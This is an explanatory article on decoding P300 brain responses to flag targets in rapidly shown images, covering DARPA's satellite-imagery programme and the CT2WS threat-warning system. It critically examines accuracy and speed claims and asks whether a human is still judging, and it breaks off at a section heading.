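# Detecting Targets from Operators' Brain Signals, and Whether a Human Is Still Judging

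## How a computer finds a target in a viewer's brain signals

Neural target detection uses a person's brain activity to search through images. A viewer watches images flash past several times a second, electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response to each one, and software picks out the images whose responses resemble the viewer's response to a target. US military programmes have tested the technique since the mid-2000s, which raises the question of whether a viewer whose brain signal marks a target is judging that the object is a target or serving as a sensor that a machine reads. The tested systems sort images or prompt a second look, and no weapon described in public sources fires on such a signal.

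Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by its relation to a "loop". A human in the loop gives each attack command. A human on the loop supervises and can stop an attack that the machine has begun. When the human is out of the loop, the machine attacks without human involvement. The Washington Times (2024) gives Israel's Iron Dome, where a person decides whether to launch an interceptor, as an example of a human in the loop. Its example of a human on the loop is US Navy ship defences that can fire on incoming missiles without an order. The Pentagon's rule, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts weapons as autonomous if they can choose and attack targets with no further operator input, whether or not a human supervises them. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests dropping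 the loop language because it wrongly implies continuous human oversight. A neural flag, meaning the software's output that an image probably contained a target, also fits these categories badly, because a human brain takes part in every detection even though the human may not have given a command.

### The brain's response to a rare target

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, along with larger voltages from blinks and tensed muscles. The mixture includes the brain's response to what the person has just seen, called an event-related potential. To isolate this response, researchers usually show the same kind of picture many times, line up the recordings at the moment each picture appeared, and average them. Activity unrelated to the pictures mostly cancels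 out, and the response remains.

The P300 is the useful response for target detection. It is a rise in voltage that is strongest over the parietal scalp, towards the back of the head. According to *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*, the P300 was first reported in 1965 and peaks between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the stimulus. The standard way to evoke it is the "oddball" task. For example, a person hears a long run of low tones with an occasional high one, and has to respond to the high ones. The rare tones evoke a larger P300 than the common ones.

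The most influential explanation, which *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection* sets out, is context updating: the P300 appears when something relevant to the task fails to match what came just before it, and the brain revises its working model of the surroundings. If that is right, the response depends heavily on what the viewer is trying to do. The same satellite photograph of an aeroplane can evoke a large P300 in someone searching for aeroplanes and a small one in someone searching for ships. (Whether the P300 comes before or after the viewer becomes aware of the target is disputed.)

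Rapid serial visual presentation, or RSVP, turns the oddball task into a search method. Images appear one after another in the same place, typically 2 to 10 per second, and the viewer looks for one kind of object. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version, in which 71 people viewed 10 images a second. One group looked for aeroplanes in satellite images, another for cars in drone footage, and another for people in street scenes. Each ten-second sequence had 100 images, about four of which contained targets.

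Researchers deliberately keep targets rare because the P300 depends on surprise and shrinks as targets become more common. The search method therefore works best when there are few targets to find. Researchers often advise keeping targets below 10% of the images, but this isn't a sharp limit. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), an RSVP dataset, targets made up 20 of every 70 images, and the averaged recordings still contained a P300 between 250 and 600 milliseconds.

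Viewers in many experiments also press a button when they see a target, but reaction times vary by more than the gap between images, so a press might be a quick response to one picture or a slow response to the one before. Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) simulated this problem in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. A common method credits any press within a second of a target as a correct detection. Across the full range of simulated viewers, its estimate of the share of targets detected was off by a median of 0.28 at two images a second and 0.52 at ten. The report's own regression method almost removes this error, but it recovers only the viewer's overall rates, not which image prompted a particular press. The brain response also comes sooner than the press, and Lees, McCullagh and colleagues (2019), in *Speed of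 Rapid Serial Visual Presentation of Pictures, Numbers and Words*, call that speed the core advantage of using brain signals.

### From voltages to a flag

A separate experiment in the Army report shows every processing step. Seventeen people viewed scenes of a simulated desert town at two images a second and looked for a person carrying a weapon. One target appeared for every 20 background scenes. A cap with 64 electrodes recorded their EEG.

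Decoding starts with calibration. The viewer watches images whose contents the experimenters already know, and the software uses the recordings as labelled examples. It cuts the EEG into one segment per image, here the full second after the image appeared. These segments overlap, so at two images a second each one also contains the start of the response to the next image, and at ten a second it contains parts of the responses to the next nine.

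Because the P300 is a slow wave, Marathe and colleagues then filtered the recording to keep only frequencies between 1 and 10.66 cycles per second, and reduced it to 32 samples a second. That still leaves 64 × 32 = 2,048 numbers for each image, while the timings in the report imply only about 70 targets per person to learn from. With so many numbers and so few examples, software can easily find patterns that are there by chance.

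The report therefore combines the electrodes before it classifies anything, with an algorithm called xDAWN. Suppose one electrode records the target response plus some background noise, and a neighbouring electrode records the same noise without the response. Subtracting the neighbour leaves the response alone. A spatial filter is a set of weights of this kind, one per electrode, and xDAWN calculates good weights from the calibration data. It begins by describing the recording as a sum:

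X = D₁A₁ + D₂A₂ + H

Here X is the recorded signal at every electrode. A₁ is the typical extra response to a target, A₂ is the response common to every image, and H is everything else. D₁ and D₂ hold the times at which targets and images appeared. Because the model includes those times, it can add up overlapping responses and so pull them apart again, which plain averaging can't do. A least-squares fit gives an estimate of A₁. The algorithm then looks for the electrode weights u that make this ratio as large as possible:

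(power of D₁A₁u) ÷ (power of Xu)

The ratio divides the strength of the weighted target response by the strength of the whole weighted recording. Marathe and colleagues kept the eight best filters, so each image is represented by 8 × 32 = 256 numbers.

A linear discriminant turns those numbers into one score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The basic formula for the weights is w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average features for targets and non-targets, and Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together. A feature gets a large weight if it differs consistently between targets and non-targets, and a small one if it mostly fluctuates. The Army report used a Bayesian version, which keeps the weights close to zero unless the data support larger ones, and handles noisy examples better.

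In an invented example, the computer takes the filtered voltage, in microvolts, at 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds. It multiplies the three values by weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, adds the results, and flags any image that scores above 4.

| Image | 300 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 + 4.0 + 1.8 = 6.4 | flagged, correctly |
| B (non-target) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6 | passed over, correctly |
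| C (non-target) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 + 2.5 + 0.6 = 4.3 | flagged, a false alarm |
| D (target) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 + 2.0 + 0.9 = 3.1 | passed over, a miss |

Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch image D but keep the false alarm on C. Raising it to 5 would remove the false alarm but still miss D. No threshold gets all four images right, because C, a non-target, scored higher than D, a target. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide which mistake is worse, and the viewer's brain signals don't settle that. Marathe and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the share of targets flagged and the share of non-targets flagged, which weights the two error rates equally.

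### Measuring how often the flag is right

Those two shares are the basic measures of performance:

- Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

In the invented case, a threshold of 4 gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate of one half each. Since both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a number that doesn't depend on it. They plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and measure the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. Images A to D form four target and non-target pairs, and the target scores higher in three of them, so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

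In the Army experiment, the average area was above 0.97, and the decoder misclassified fewer than 10% of targets and fewer than 10% of background scenes. These results are very good, but the set-up made the task easier. The pace was slow, and the only alternative to a target in this condition was a scene with no person in it. The researchers also inspected the recordings afterwards and removed stretches spoiled by blinks and muscle activity, which nobody could do by eye in a live system. Participants also pressed a button when they saw a target, with a median delay of about 515 milliseconds. The press fell inside the one-second segment, so the decoder may have picked up some brain activity from the finger movement.

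Even an accurate decoder produces many false flags when targets are rare. If 4% of 10,000 images contain a target, a decoder with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 flags 360 of the 400 images with targets and 960 of the 9,600 others. Only 27% of the flags are correct. The decoder is still useful for image triage, a fast first pass before closer inspection, because an analyst can look at 1,320 images instead of 10,000 while missing only a tenth of the targets. If each flag triggered an action without a second look, nearly three in four actions would be mistakes.

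The score can also help to identify which flags may be wrong. Marathe and colleagues used the distance between a score and the threshold as a measure of confidence. In a simulation, handing the least confident 20% of images back to a person for labelling cut the target-detection error by 36%. They assumed that a person with unlimited time never makes a mistake, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

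### Why a single look is hard to decode

Averaging makes the P300 look clearer than it is in any single recording. Random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so sixteen repetitions cut it to a quarter. Brain-controlled spelling systems depend on averaging. The user stares at a letter in a grid while rows and columns flash repeatedly, and the flashes that include the letter evoke a P300. Ma, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Modeling of EEG Channel Interactions Improves P300 Brain-Computer Interface Performance*, identified a median of 96.4% of letters correctly in recordings from 55 people, using all 15 repetitions for each letter. An image search normally shows each picture only once, and repeating every picture would sacrifice the speed that makes the method attractive. Accuracy figures from spelling systems therefore shouldn't be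 applied to target detection.

Targets are harder to detect when items are shown faster. Lees and colleagues showed 15 people pictures, numbers and words at different speeds. Detection was significantly less accurate when each item stayed up for 100 to 200 milliseconds than for 300 to 400, and the P300 was smaller. *A Cascade xDAWN EEGNet Structure for Unified Visual evoked Related Potential Detection*, which feeds xDAWN's output into a neural network, reports a similar decline. The method's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of targets and non-targets classified correctly, which would be 0.5 for guessing) was 0.81 at 5 images a second and 0.65 at 20.

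People also differ in the shape, timing and location of their responses, so weights that suit one viewer can fail on another. Most decoders therefore train on the person who will use them, usually on the same search task. Training takes time. In the aeroplane and street-scene tasks of Li and colleagues, each participant viewed about 14,000 images, including 560 targets, in ten blocks of around five minutes. Researchers are now trying to remove this training step, called calibration. In one EEG dataset of 16 people, *Render EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Calibration-Free* reports the same average score, 0.757, with personal training and with a calibration-free method. Individual scores with personal training ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, and removing calibration doesn't make a weak signal easier to detect.

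The attentional blink can also cause viewers to miss targets. According to *Visual attention*, people spot a single target in a fast stream almost perfectly, even when each letter appears for 10 milliseconds with a 90-millisecond gap. When they look for two targets, though, they often miss the later one if it comes 200 to 600 milliseconds after the earlier one. At ten images a second, that covers the second to the sixth image after a target. *Quick Minds Slowed Down* found a P300 when viewers reported the later target and none when they missed it, so a decoder that relies on the P300 would miss it too.

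Experimenters can avoid the attentional blink by spacing out the targets. Marathe and colleagues put at least two background scenes after every target, which at their pace kept targets at least a second and a half apart. Nobody can do this with unsearched imagery, because they don't yet know where the targets are. A convoy spread over several neighbouring frames, for example, can trigger the blink. Slowing the stream or showing the images again in a different order helps, but both take more time.

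### Decoders in 2025 and 2026

Research on the technique has been steady but modest in volume. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Paradigm in Brain-Computer Interface*, found 86 papers on RSVP interfaces from 2015 to 2024. Few tested varied kinds of target across different groups of people, or combined EEG with other signals in those settings. The literature therefore has less evidence on how well a decoder transfers to a new viewer and a new search, as it would have to in a working system.

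Li and colleagues tested that directly by training decoders on one group searching for one kind of object, then trying them without calibration on different people searching for something else. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of non-targets correctly rejected. HDCA, a linear method from 2006, and TFF-Former, a neural network from 2022, both use EEG alone. ELIPformer is Li and colleagues' new system.

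| Trained on → tested on | HDCA | TFF-Former | ELIPformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars → aeroplanes | 82.4% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| People → aeroplanes | 78.1% | 83.0% | 89.4% |
| Aeroplanes → cars | 81.5% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| People → cars | 74.5% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| Aeroplanes → people | 75.8% | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Cars → people | 72.9% | 77.4% | 82.9% |

After sixteen years of work on decoding, TFF-Former scores between two and five percentage points higher than HDCA on this test. ELIPformer does clearly better, but it also analyses the images with a model trained on pictures and text, so its lead doesn't come from decoding brain signals alone. The modest progress suggests that the main obstacle is how little information one scalp recording contains, more than any weakness in the software.

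Other recent work accepts the noise and asks how much evidence to collect before acting. Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, studied recordings from 63 people in tasks that repeat each stimulus. They define Gain as the fraction of repetitions saved by stopping early, and Conservation as the fraction of the full accuracy that survives. A designer then picks a number α between 0 and 1 and maximises

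α × Gain + (1 − α) × Conservation

Suppose stopping after 2 of 20 repetitions keeps 70% of the accuracy, and stopping after 10 keeps all of it. If α, the weight given to speed, is 0.75, the early stop scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.625. If α is 0.25, the later stop scores higher, at 0.875 against 0.75. In the smaller of the study's two datasets, about 90% of results reached at least 80% accuracy under the cautious setting, compared with about 60% under the fast one. The study also found that information transfer rate, the field's most widely used combined score, behaves much like a fast setting. Rankings based on it therefore favour quick decoders over reliable ones, which is tolerable for typing but makes the rankings a poor guide where errors have serious consequences.

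Performance can still drop sharply outside the usual setup of a seated viewer and a monitor. In *Target Selection with a Disappearing-Stimulus Mixed-Reality P300 Interface* (2026), six people wearing headsets tried to select one of 25 positions by attending to it. After 15 rounds of cues, the decoder identified the right position in 18 of 48 trials, compared with about two expected by guessing. Results varied considerably between people, and a single classifier trained on both types of cue had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6.

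## Sorting satellite images by analysts' brain responses

Satellite imagery suits a fast but error-prone decoder. An analyst may search hundreds of square kilometres for a handful of missile sites, so targets are rare, as the P300 requires. When the decoder flags an image by mistake, the analyst loses only the time needed to look again.

Researchers at Columbia University built an early system of this kind. Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006), in *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search*, tested it on five people, using 59 electrodes and sequences of 2,500 images. Healy and Smeaton, in *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search*, call the experiment the seminal work in the area and say the targets were people in forest scenes. A linear classifier scored the brain's response to each image, and the computer re-sorted the sequence by score. On average, this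 put 92% of the target images among the first 250, compared with about 10% in a random order. Despite the name "computer vision", a person did all the recognising in this version, and the computer only read the EEG and sorted the images.

Sorting also requires no preset threshold, because whoever reviews the re-ordered stack can decide when to stop. A related Columbia paper, *Single-trial analysis of EEG during rapid visual discrimination*, reports that sorting by brain response improved the search compared with using viewers' deliberate responses alone.

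### DARPA's programme and the San Diego prototype

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began its Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts programme in 2005. Its partner was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and intelligence services. According to Seffers's *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*, analysts normally zoom in on a large image and scroll across it, but the new systems would cut the image into small pieces, or "chips", and flash them in front of the analyst. Every chip that evoked a P300 would go into a smaller folder for inspection.

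A team led from the University of California San Diego built one of the first prototypes, and Makeig (2007), in *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team*, explains why the order of the chips matters. Moving across the image in stripes gave viewers motion sickness at high speed. A random order removed any sense of place and made the decoder's timing errors more serious. At 12 chips a second, the decoder can easily credit a response to the chip just before or after the right one. The flag still lands close to the target if neighbouring chips are shown together, but it may be kilometres away if the order is random.

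The team therefore divided the area into clusters of seven neighbouring chips and showed the chips within each cluster in random order before moving to the next. This also reduced sudden jumps from, say, desert to city, which can evoke a surprise response resembling the response to a target. Surprise causes viewers to miss targets, too. In a side experiment, viewers looked for animals in photographs shown at 20 a second. When the researchers reordered the sequences so that the pictures around the target were more startling, people missed animals that earlier viewers had found easily.

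Each burst in the main test lasted about four seconds and contained 49 chips. Afterwards the analyst pressed a button to report no targets, one target or more than one, and the software rescaled its scores to match. If the analyst reported none, it set every score in that burst to zero. Makeig's reason was that, in pilot data, the team could not reliably detect a target that the viewer had failed to report, and trying to do so produced too many false alarms. The analyst's conscious report could therefore cancel every flag in a burst in the San Diego system, although articles about the programme, including Seffers's, describe a signal that arrives before the analyst consciously notices anything.

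Three NGA analysts tested the system by looking for helipads. On average, it flagged 99 of 111 chips with targets, a hit rate of 89%. It also flagged 3,054 of roughly 16,550 chips without targets, a false alarm rate of about 18%. Only about 3% of the flagged chips had targets, but the flagged chips made up less than a fifth of the total. Two of the analysts had calibrated the decoder on aeroplanes, so the decoder did not need examples of the object they were looking for.

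The average area under the ROC curve was 0.88 across all bursts, but it fell to 0.67 in bursts where the analyst had correctly reported a target. In those bursts, the button press already indicates that a target is present, and the EEG is needed only to identify which of the 49 chips prompted the report. Much of the overall accuracy therefore came from the analyst's deliberate answer. Makeig suspected that the imagery partly caused the weak result. Some helipads were faint or cut off at the edge of a chip, which could delay recognition and so shift the brain response. Helipads also appeared in groups, with more than three in 11 of the 45 bursts that had targets.

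The same analysts also searched a similar area in the ordinary way and found, on average, only 28 of its 113 helipads. This comparison overstates the new system's advantage. Makeig calls the speed results from the ordinary search unrepresentative because the analysts rushed, possibly because of their instructions. The figure of 113 came from a later search that covered the area systematically, without flashing the images. Some of the advantage over ordinary searching may therefore come from having a person look at all of the ground, which can be done without EEG.

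### Three prototypes

By the last phase, three systems were competing in an NGA test facility, with image analysts as users. All three recorded EEG but used it differently.

Teledyne combined EEG with eye tracking. With an eye tracker, the measurement can start when the viewer's gaze settles on something instead of when a picture appears. Aguilar, Connolly and colleagues (2012) describe a method of this kind in a Teledyne patent, *Fixation-locked measurement of brain responses to stimuli*. The method lets people look around a scene freely, which is closer to how analysts normally work.

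Columbia and the company Neuromatters built a system that let analysts jump between promising places in a satellite image. *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, by Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues, describes a test of one version in a search for surface-to-air missile sites. Image-recognition software first chose the 40 likeliest chips from a large satellite image. The researchers mixed these with 760 others, to keep targets rare, and showed the analyst all 800 at five a second. The decoder then ranked the chips by the analyst's brain response. The analyst opened the original image in standard imagery software and used a toolbar to move from one high-ranking location to the next, inspecting each with the usual tools before deciding what it was.

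*Rapid image analysis using neural signals* (Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2008) describes a Honeywell system that combined brain responses with key presses. Viewers had to press a key as soon as they saw a target. One classifier scored the EEG around each chip, and another scored the key presses. The software then added the two scores, giving the EEG twice the weight because its timing is more precise. Key presses were still useful, and for some people they work better than EEG. The result was a contour map laid over the satellite image, with hotspots where a target seemed likely. Analysts zoomed in on the hotspots to confirm them.

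A hotspot in this design can reflect a deliberate act, an evoked response or both. *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis*, by Mathan, Ververs and colleagues, describes an earlier Honeywell test that tied hotspots even more closely to the deliberate act. The map in that test showed only scores close to a key press. As in San Diego, the brain signal mostly helped to locate something the viewer had already reported seeing.

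### What the speed claims measure

Reports on the programme give gains of anywhere from two to about seven times. The figures come from different tests and measure different things.

In Honeywell's earlier test, six graduate students used the EEG system, while 17 of the company's engineers and scientists searched the same satellite image with ordinary mapping software. The five targets were three golf courses, an oil depot and a tanker. The EEG group took an average of 1.33 minutes to find 80% of them, compared with 7.20 minutes for the other group. The groups consisted of different people, and the students scanned the image twice at each of four speeds, so some may have remembered where the targets were. But the researchers told the ordinary searchers how many targets there were, which let them stop after finding the last one.

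The 2008 test was better designed. Seven military analysts searched for missile sites with and without the EEG system, in images covering more than 200 square kilometres on average. They searched 0.86 square kilometres a second with it and 0.15 without it. They found 96% of targets with it and 87% without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. The map had an average of 3.9 false hotspots, compared with 0.8 false detections in the ordinary search.

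The figure of 0.86 square kilometres a second is less impressive than it looks, because it appears to be simply the speed at which the computer showed the pictures. Each chip covered 0.09 square kilometres. Six analysts saw ten chips a second, or 0.9 square kilometres, and the seventh saw one every 150 milliseconds, or 0.6 square kilometres a second. Those seven rates have an average of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.11, the same figures that Mathan and colleagues report. The figure seems to leave out pauses between bursts, calibration, and the time spent zooming in on hotspots.

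The programme's largest claim comes from its second phase. According to documents that Seffers cites, 12 Defense Department analysts searched areas of 225 to 300 square kilometres for missile sites and urban helipads, and the new systems improved on traditional methods by at least 600 percent. Taken literally, that means at least seven times the original performance, although people often use "600 percent" loosely to mean six times. Seffers doesn't say whether the improvement was in time, area covered or targets found.

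In MIT Technology Review's *Subliminal Search* (2006), Paul Sajda of Columbia said the team aimed to increase search speed by 300 percent. Misha Pavel, who worked on the Honeywell system, told the magazine that it was too early to know whether the approach would work in real applications. BAE Systems' *Inside the Analyst's Mind* (2012) reported that analysts' efficiency had increased by 300 percent, citing Sajda, who worked with Neuromatters. BAE Systems sells the imagery software used in that work, and its article doesn't define efficiency or give the number of analysts. The figure may come from the missile-site test by Sajda and colleagues, which found a fourfold gain, equivalent to a 300 percent increase.

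| Source | Gain | Who searched | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathan and colleagues, earlier test | 5.4 times | 6 students with EEG, 17 staff without | Time to find 80% of five targets |
| Mathan and colleagues, 2008 test | 5.7 times | 7 military analysts, both ways | Area shown or searched per second |
| Seffers, on phase two | At least 600 percent | 12 Defense Department analysts | Unspecified "improvement" |
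| Sajda and colleagues | About 4 times | 5 people | Share of all targets found per minute |
| BAE Systems | 300 percent | Experienced analysts, number not given | Unspecified "efficiency" |
| Seffers, quoting the programme manager | At least 2 times | Forecast before the final results | Rate of searching terrain |

The Columbia test comes closer than Honeywell's to measuring the whole job. Its graph of targets found over time includes the flashing, which took less than five minutes, and the inspection that followed. It leaves out calibration, which typically required 25 to 35 blocks of 100 training images, or roughly 4 to 12 minutes of viewing at the speeds used. The comparison also can't show how much the EEG contributed, because the ordinary searchers had to search the entire picture without the software that had narrowed it to 40 places.

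Todd Hughes, the programme's manager at DARPA, had the second-phase results when he told Seffers that he expected the method to "at least double" the rate of searching. That caution makes sense once the time needed to check hotspots is included. At the 2008 speeds, an analyst needs about 22 minutes to search 200 square kilometres normally and about 4 minutes to watch the chips. If the map then shows ten hotspots and each takes half a minute to check, the total rises to 9 minutes, making the search about two and a half times as fast as normal instead of nearly six times. With 3,000 false flags, as in San Diego, checking could use up all the time saved, although neighbouring flags often cover the same spot and an analyst could dismiss them together.

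### Combining several viewers

Showing the same images to several people and pooling their brain signals can reduce false flags without slowing the stream. With three viewers, averaging reduces noise that is independent between people to about 58% of its original size.

*Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes three ways to pool signals from several viewers. Researchers can average the raw EEG and decode it as if it came from one person, feed features from each viewer's EEG into a single classifier, or give each viewer a separate classifier and combine the outputs by voting. The review finds that voting often works best, especially when it uses the classifiers' scores instead of their yes-or-no answers.

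Choosing between a majority vote and an average can change which images the system flags. Suppose the threshold is 4, and one image scores 3.4, 3.8 and 5.7 for three viewers. A majority vote would not flag the image, because only one score is above 4. The average is 4.3, so averaging would flag it, even though two of the three viewers' own signals would not. This makes it harder to describe the flag as any one person's judgment.

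Stoica, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-brain fusion and applications to intelligence analysis*, extended the DARPA programme's approach to groups and found that pooled EEG outperformed a single operator's. Matran-Fernandez and Poli (2017), in *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting*, measured the gain from pooling on the harder task of working out how far left or right a target was in an aerial image. They used a brain response that differs between the two sides of the head when attention moves to one side. With images shown at 5 to 10 a second, groups of three improved the area under the ROC curve by a median of up to 21 percentage points over single viewers. Groups gained more when their members performed similarly.

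Pooling helps less when everyone misses the same targets. In the San Diego team's animal experiment, all eight viewers detected the same target 15 times more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, because some pictures were easy and others hard. When nobody notices a target, a pooled decoder has little to find. Pooling also uses more of the analysts' time, which the programme set out to save. Three analysts watching the same stream cover a third as many images as they could separately, so the extra accuracy has to justify the two additional people.

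Work on pooling has continued outside the DARPA programme. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2020) published recordings for studying whether a group's decoder still works in a later session, in *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces* examines which viewers to combine.

### Whether the agency adopted a system

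When Seffers wrote, about six years after the programme began, the competition was over but its results were still being analysed. The NGA had yet to decide which prototypes to field, "if any". No known public record shows that it fielded one, but an intelligence agency might not announce such a decision, so it may not have rejected all three. The published evidence therefore comes from trials, and nobody outside the government can check how the method would perform over months of ordinary work.

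The Army was still running basic demonstrations several years later. Defense One's *Mind-reading computer could boost ISR image analysis* (2015) describes a test in which a soldier viewed pictures of boats, pandas, strawberries, butterflies and chandeliers, and a computer used EEG to identify which category the soldier had in mind.

*LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, written for the House Armed Services Committee, reports that the NGA's analysts now use computer vision, including tools like those in the Pentagon's Maven programme. The agency has also selected HRL Laboratories to continue work on a system that measures analysts' brain and body signals while they use new AI tools, to assess how well the tools help them.

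## The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System and its reported results

DARPA also applied the technique to soldiers watching the ground around them. Its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS) aimed to help troops without drones or advanced radar spot people and vehicles at long range. The reported false alarm rate looks far better than that of the San Diego satellite-image prototype, at roughly 0.2% of what DARPA calls "target events", compared with 18% of image chips in San Diego. The hit rate was about the same, at 91%. DARPA published the CT2WS figures in a press release, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), which gave few details of the test.

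### From binoculars to a camera on a tripod

In February 2007, DARPA (2007) invited potential bidders to a workshop on the planned programme, and contracts followed in 2008. Northrop Grumman (2008) announced a 12-month first phase worth $6.7 million. Its design, called HORNET, combined long-range optics with a helmet that recorded the wearer's EEG. DARPA had the option to fund two more phases, which would end in a handheld device. The company had not yet built a bench-top version when it predicted that soldiers would gain up to 20 minutes' advantage over an enemy.

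HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, led another team. According to Microwave Journal's *HRL to continue work on bio-inspired cognitive technology threat warning system*, the team's first prototype had a 20-by-20-degree field of view and was tested at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The second phase widened the view to 120 by 20 degrees. The subcontractors included the University of Southern California, Advanced Brain Monitoring and Neuro-Matters Consulting, apparently the same company that worked with Columbia on satellite images. Georgia Tech was on both HRL's team and Northrop Grumman's. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* also lists the University of California San Diego among the developers.

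In May 2011 HRL won a 15-month contract for the third phase. HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) reported that the system had outperformed expert binocular users in desert and tropical field tests, but gave no figures. DARPA announced the programme's success in September 2012. HRL's notice of the announcement is dated 2011, apparently by mistake. By then the "binoculars" had become a camera on a tripod, computers and an EEG cap. The teams had tested the equipment in the desert at Yuma, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country at Camp Roberts in California. DARPA gave Army officials a final demonstration at Fort Belvoir in Virginia.

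### From the camera to the operator's click

DARPA's release lists the main components, and HRL's patents describe how they fit together. A patent can cover options that the inventors never used in the field, so the tested version may have differed in some details from the patents' description.

The camera has 120 megapixels and covers 120 degrees. It consists of several fixed cameras with slightly overlapping views, which record the whole scene continuously. With a single swivelling camera, an operator who is zoomed in on one thing may miss something else moving past.

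Software then searches for anything unusual. In *System for surveillance by integrating radar with a panoramic staring sensor* (2017), an HRL patent, the software builds a model of the scene's normal appearance from about 50 frames and compares each new frame with it. It draws a box around any patch that has changed and gives higher scores to patches that differ more from the model. Every 30 seconds or so, it passes on the patches with the highest scores. Because this step detects change and motion, it also picks up birds and swaying branches.

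The operator wears the EEG cap and sees the selected patches as small pictures or short clips, about ten a second. A decoder calibrated on that operator scores each one. DARPA also says in its release that the brain can respond to something the person hasn't consciously noticed, but this is disputed.

The software discards so many empty images in advance that targets are no longer rare, which shrinks the P300 and makes decoding harder. Targets also arrive in bursts, because the system collects images in sweeps across the scene and a person walking through it can appear in several neighbouring patches. The San Diego team had deliberately kept neighbouring chips together. Khosla, Keegan and Martin (2016), in *Optimal Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) Spacing and Fusion*, another HRL patent, recommend separating them. Their system sweeps across the scene three times and shows every third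 image on each pass.

They also remove the images that the software rates most likely to contain targets before the operator sees the stream. In data from one field test, removing every image with an estimated target probability above 0.53 took out 54.2% of the targets, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. In this design, the computer alone would therefore pick out more than half the targets, and the operator's brain signals would help with the harder ones.

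HRL Laboratories' *Graphical display and user-interface for high-speed triage* describes a "threat chip display" for images with high EEG scores. The display arranges the images in a grid with the highest score at the top left. The operator takes a second look at these images and deliberately clicks on the real targets. If a clip is unclear, the operator can switch to live video or see where it fits in the wider scene.

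The operator may never look again at images with low scores, because the operator can set a minimum score for the display and the radar patent allows the system to leave out images below a threshold. A person deliberately confirms each image that the system reports as a target, but a weak brain response can be enough to discard an image that contains a target. The operator can also tell the software to leave part of the scene, such as a large rock close to the camera, out of later displays.

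### The false alarm figures

According to DARPA's release, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. When a person wearing the EEG cap reviewed the images, the number fell to five, "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour", and the system recognised 91% of targets. As shares of the target events:

- Software alone: 810 ÷ 2,304 = 35%
- With a person in the cap: 5 ÷ 2,304 = 0.2%

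DARPA doesn't define a target event. The phrase most likely means every image that the software considered or passed on, with or without a target. If most of these had no target, 0.2% is close to a true false alarm rate. If the phrase meant a real target, one would have appeared every 1.6 seconds, which is hard to believe of a field test. The percentages also wouldn't be false alarm rates, which are shares of non-targets. If it meant an alarm raised by the software, 810 of the 2,304 alarms would have been false. About 65% of the images would then have contained targets, far too many for a method that depends on targets being rare.

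On that reading, the operator would spend about 3 minutes and 50 seconds of each hour watching the stream, because 2,304 images would be shown at ten a second. Breaks and checking flagged images would add to that time.

The result is surprisingly good for EEG alone. A decoder that found 91% of targets with a false alarm rate of 0.2% would have an area under the ROC curve above 0.9, regardless of the rest of the curve. The Army laboratory experiment exceeded 0.9, but with slow, simple scenes. Khosla and colleagues tested one volunteer on video recorded at Yuma and got an area of only 0.60. Spacing out the images raised it to 0.64, and removing the software's most confident choices as well raised it to 0.72. They had picked crowded clips to show the benefit of their method, so the decoder would probably do better on ordinary footage.

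The five false alarms may instead be those left after the operator had checked the flagged images and clicked on the real targets. DARPA credits the improvement to "EEG-based human filtering", but doesn't say in its release at which stage the testers counted false alarms. If they counted after the clicks, much of the drop from 810 to five could have come from the operator's careful check of the images.

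### Who took part, and what they watched

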